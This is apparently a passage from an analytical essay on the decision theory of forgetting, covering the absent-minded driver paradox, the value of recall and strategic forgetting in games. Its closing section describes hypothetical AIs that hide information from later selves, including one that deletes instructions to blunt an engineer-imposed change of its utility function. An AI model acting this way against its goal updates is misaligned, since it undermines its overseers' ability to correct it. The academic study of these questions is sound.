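$$4q(1-q) + (1-q)^2$$

This is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Chance helps him because he can't deliberately act differently at two moments he can't tell apart. It helps for the same reason in Orseau and Ring's theorem about random policies.

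*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the *value of recall* as the ratio of a player's utility with perfect memory to its utility without it. For the driver, this is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. Perfect memory here restores only what the player once knew. In one of the paper's games, the player's best result is 2/3 with forgetting and 3/2 with perfect memory. Also learning the outcome of a chance event it had never observed would raise the result to 2, but the paper doesn't count that further gain as a benefit of memory.

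They also prove that if a lone player plays optimally, the utility it loses by forgetting comes entirely from absentmindedness and chance in the outside world. Absentmindedness means returning to a situation without knowing that one has been there before, as the driver does. The random position of the prize behind the doors is an example of such chance.

AIXI could not be the driver, because passing the first exit adds an entry to its history. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, point out that MDPs and POMDPs also assume that the agent forgets nothing. A modeller can keep agent and environment separate and still describe the driver by adding *information sets*, which are groups of situations the agent can't tell apart. The agent's policy must give each action the same probability in every situation in a group.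 This makes planning harder. A computer can efficiently find a lone player's best plan if the player has perfect memory, but with forgetting the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

### How should the driver reason at the exit?

Suppose the driver can't randomise, so he plans to keep going. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving the highway now has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1 for continuing, so he wants to change his plan. But if he leaves at any exit he reaches, this must be the first one, and leaving gives him 0. Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical because he has learned nothing he didn't expect and his preferences haven't changed.

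Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. If he exits with probability 1/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so at an exit he should think he is at the first with probability 3/5. If he then picks a new probability for this exit and any later one, his best choice is 2/3 rather than 1/3. Exiting with probability 5/9 is the only plan he has no reason to change when he reasons this way. Evaluated from the bar, that plan is worth only about 1.19.

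Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no inconsistency, because the driver controls only what he does at the exit where he is and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he leaves at the other exit with probability 1/3, then leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. So he has no reason to depart from the plan he made at the bar.

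Piccione and Rubinstein had worked out this approach themselves, but they don't accept it as the only correct one. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a response to their critics, they ask why a driver who changes his mind now shouldn't treat this as evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also criticise Gilboa, who argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that such problems should be modelled so that no agent faces the same information set twice on one route. Gilboa's version has two separate agents, each equally likely to act first. If one always exits and the other always continues, their expected payoff is 2, which the real driver can't achieve.

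In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) blames the driver's beliefs instead. The 3/5 comes from counting each visit to an exit separately, as "thirders" do in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, without remembering any earlier waking. "Halfers" leave the probability of each complete sequence of events unchanged. If the driver judges every plan by the complete trips it would produce, each plan is worth the same at the exit as at the bar, and 1/3 remains the best probability.

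Piccione and Rubinstein considered a belief rule like the halfers' and found that the conflict remained. But they kept the driver's belief about his location fixed while he changed his plan. They also objected that such beliefs can make him lose money. Suppose a coin toss determines whether he passes one exit or two that look identical. At each exit, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if there is only one exit and costs $1 if there are two. A halfer thinks the two cases are equally likely and accepts every time, so he wins $1.10 or loses $2, for an average loss of 45 cents.

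Tewolde and colleagues match each kind of belief with a suitable decision theory. A thirder should use causal decision theory and assume that the present choice changes nothing at other exits. A halfer should use evidential decision theory and assume that the same choice applies at every exit that looks the same. With either pairing, an agent following the best plan has no reason to abandon it. The dispute between thirders and halfers doesn't affect how much the driver loses by forgetting, because no plan without memory is worth more than 4/3.

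### Limited storage

Forgetting can help when the agent's memory is full, because the agent can't store a new fact while keeping an old one and ignoring it. Suppose a robot has space for one fact. Remembering the code to a locker adds 0.3 to its expected utility, and remembering which door hides a prize would add 0.5. If the robot has stored the code and then sees which door hides the prize, overwriting the code raises its expected utility by 0.2. With a second space it would keep both facts, so it gains from the freed space and not from forgetting the code.

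Programs that play poker make a similar trade. The full game is too large to represent exactly, so they often work out a strategy for a simplified game in which players forget less important details. Berker and colleagues call this a crucial part of the strongest poker algorithms. But deciding what to keep can be hard. They prove that finding the best use of a limited amount of extra memory is NP-hard even for a lone player.

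Storing goals also takes up memory. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has settled the conjecture, it could delete the part of its utility function that no longer applies. It would lose nothing, because that part could never affect another decision.

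For agents built on language models, it is harder to tell which records will matter. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. They found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from errors in it or discarding it. They warn that an agent condensing its notes may delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, even if the summary still does well on general tests of recall.

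They also warn that irrelevant memories can distract an agent and that old ones can override fresh observations because nothing marks them as expired. Good's theorem assumes that an agent uses its memories correctly, so it does not apply to an agent that makes these mistakes. If the agent can't learn to ignore an outdated address, for example, it may do better after deleting the address, however much storage it has.

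A Cartesian model can express a storage limit by giving the agent a finite set of internal states, as Abel and colleagues do for bounded agents. If storage is unlimited but uses resources, the designer has to subtract a penalty for that use from the agent's utility. The utility function then depends on how much the agent stores, but not on what the memories contain.

### When others react to what the agent remembers

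Memory can also hurt an agent by making others trust it less. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice is deciding whether to let an investment bot called Bobble manage her money after a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation, but if it cheats afterwards, it runs off with her money. Running off is worth 15 to Bobble, honest investment earns each of them 10, and if Alice walks away, she keeps 1 and Bobble gets 0.

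If Bobble remembers whether the trial is over, it will behave well during the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice expects this and walks away. If Bobble can't remember, it is in the same position as the driver, but with payoffs of 0, 15 and 10. Cheating with probability *q* each time gives it

$$15q(1-q) + 10(1-q)^2$$

which is highest at *q* = 0. So the forgetful Bobble never cheats, Alice trusts it, and both get 10. This would change if running off were worth more than 20, because Bobble would then cheat some of the time.

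A Bobble with a memory could promise to ignore it, but Alice would have no reason to believe the promise. If Bobble secretly regained its memory, Alice would still trust it, and Bobble would get 15. Neyman (1991) proves a general result of this kind in *The positive value of information* by treating the games with and without the extra information as parts of one larger game. If only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium. The harm to Bobble therefore comes from Alice knowing that it remembers.

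Information can hurt a player in other games too. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues give the example of games with a first-mover advantage, where the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move (*Value of information in noncooperative games*, 2014). For instance, if one driver has visibly committed to crossing a narrow bridge, the other has to give way. A driver who couldn't see the commitment, or who was known to forget it at once, would be harder to force into giving way.

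Miller and colleagues make a related argument about blackmail. An AI could change its utility function so that giving in to a blackmailer would rank very low, and let potential blackmailers see the change. If they believed it would never give in, they would probably leave it alone. This argument is about changing the AI's goals, not its memory. It requires that the AI expects the change to bring better results by its old utility function, that it cares how others treat it, and that those others can at least partly observe its new utility function.

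One can extend the argument to memory by replacing the observable goal with an observable gap in the agent's knowledge. Suppose a guard knows the code to a vault. Knowing it is worth 1, but there is a 20% chance that robbers will threaten the guard for it, which would lower the guard's utility by 10. Remembering the code is worth 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, while forgetting it is worth 0 if the robbers can tell that the guard has forgotten. If they can't tell, they will make the threat anyway, and the guard will have no code to give them.

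Forgetting can also help an agent that never lies. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if they don't know. An honest AI will announce that its castle is strong when it is, so attackers take silence as a sign of weakness. If the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, an honest AI loses 5 on average. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI known to be willing to lie would lose only 2, because nobody would believe its announcements.

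An honest AI could achieve the same result by always forgetting how strong the castle is, if the attackers knew that it did. Forgetting only when the castle is weak would not help, because the attackers could then infer weakness from a blank memory, just as they could from silence.

People may have their own reasons for wanting an AI to forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that must judge a human driver's skill but isn't allowed to store information about that person. They also discuss testing an AI in simulation before others rely on it. An AI that can't tell whether it is in the simulation is in a similar position to Bobble, which can't tell whether the trial is over.

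Another person can act on a prediction of what the agent will learn before it learns anything. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, and $2 in a white box if she predicted that it wouldn't. The agent thinks both predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, for an expected $1. If it looks, it concludes that she predicted this and takes the black box. Before looking, it values that box at only 50 cents, so it does better not to look, although the weather has nothing to do with the money. An agent deciding whether to keep a weather report would face the same choice if the predictor had filled the boxes according to whether she expected it to keep the report.

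In an ordinary Cartesian model, Alice can react to what Bobble does, but not directly to what it remembers. Berker and colleagues solve this with a game whose information sets Alice knows, so she can work out how a forgetful Bobble will behave. A modeller could also make Bobble's memory state an input to the environment. For Bobble to choose whether to forget, the game needs an earlier move, visible to Alice, in which Bobble can switch off its record of the trial. Bobble would switch it off, because it gets 10 with the record off and 0 with it on.

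### When the later self has different goals

An agent may also want to keep information from its later self. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that changes its goals to win people's trust and later suspects that its earlier self planned to change them back. It considers whether that earlier self gave it false memories to hide the plan, and uses considerable computing power to search for a hidden program that would restore the old goals. The two selves want different things, so each could gain by controlling what the other knows.

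The agent in w1 can face this problem without valuing its memory. Suppose its utility function ranks whole world-histories, and assigns 0 to staying in w1 and −5 to killing everyone to reach w2. Engineers are about to replace this function with one that ranks only the external state and assigns 10 to moving to w2. If the agent still has the instructions for reaching w2 after the change, it will follow them. Keeping the instructions therefore has a utility of −5 under its present function, and deleting them has a utility of 0.

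If the instructions also had harmless uses worth 2, and the change had probability *r*, keeping them would be worth 2 − 5*r*, so the agent would delete them if *r* were above 40%. Deleting them helps only if its later self can't work them out again. The agent also has to predict that its later self will act on the new goals, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. An agent that assumed its present policy would continue would see no reason to delete anything.

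A Cartesian model can include a change of goals, as Everitt and colleagues' model does. For the agent to be able to hide something from its later self, the model would also need a memory that the agent can erase and later policies that depend only on what remains in that memory. AIXI's equation has none of these three features, so AIXI cannot plan to hide anything from a later self.
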